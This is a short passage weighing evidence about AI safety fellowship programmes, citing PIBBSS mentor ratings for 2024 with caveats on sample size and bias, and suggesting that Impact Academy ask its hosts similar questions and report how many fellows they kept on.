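PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has published ratings from its mentors. For its 2024 programme, six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again. Most also considered the mentoring more useful than their usual work. The sample is small, and people who agree to mentor probably already favour the programme. Still, they had watched the fellows work and could weigh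 the results against the other work they might have done in that time.

Impact Academy could ask its hosts the same questions. It could also report how many fellows each host kept on, which would be stronger evidence than a rating because the host would be spending its own money. But a host might turn down a good fellow because it has no vacancy or the fellow can't get a visa.
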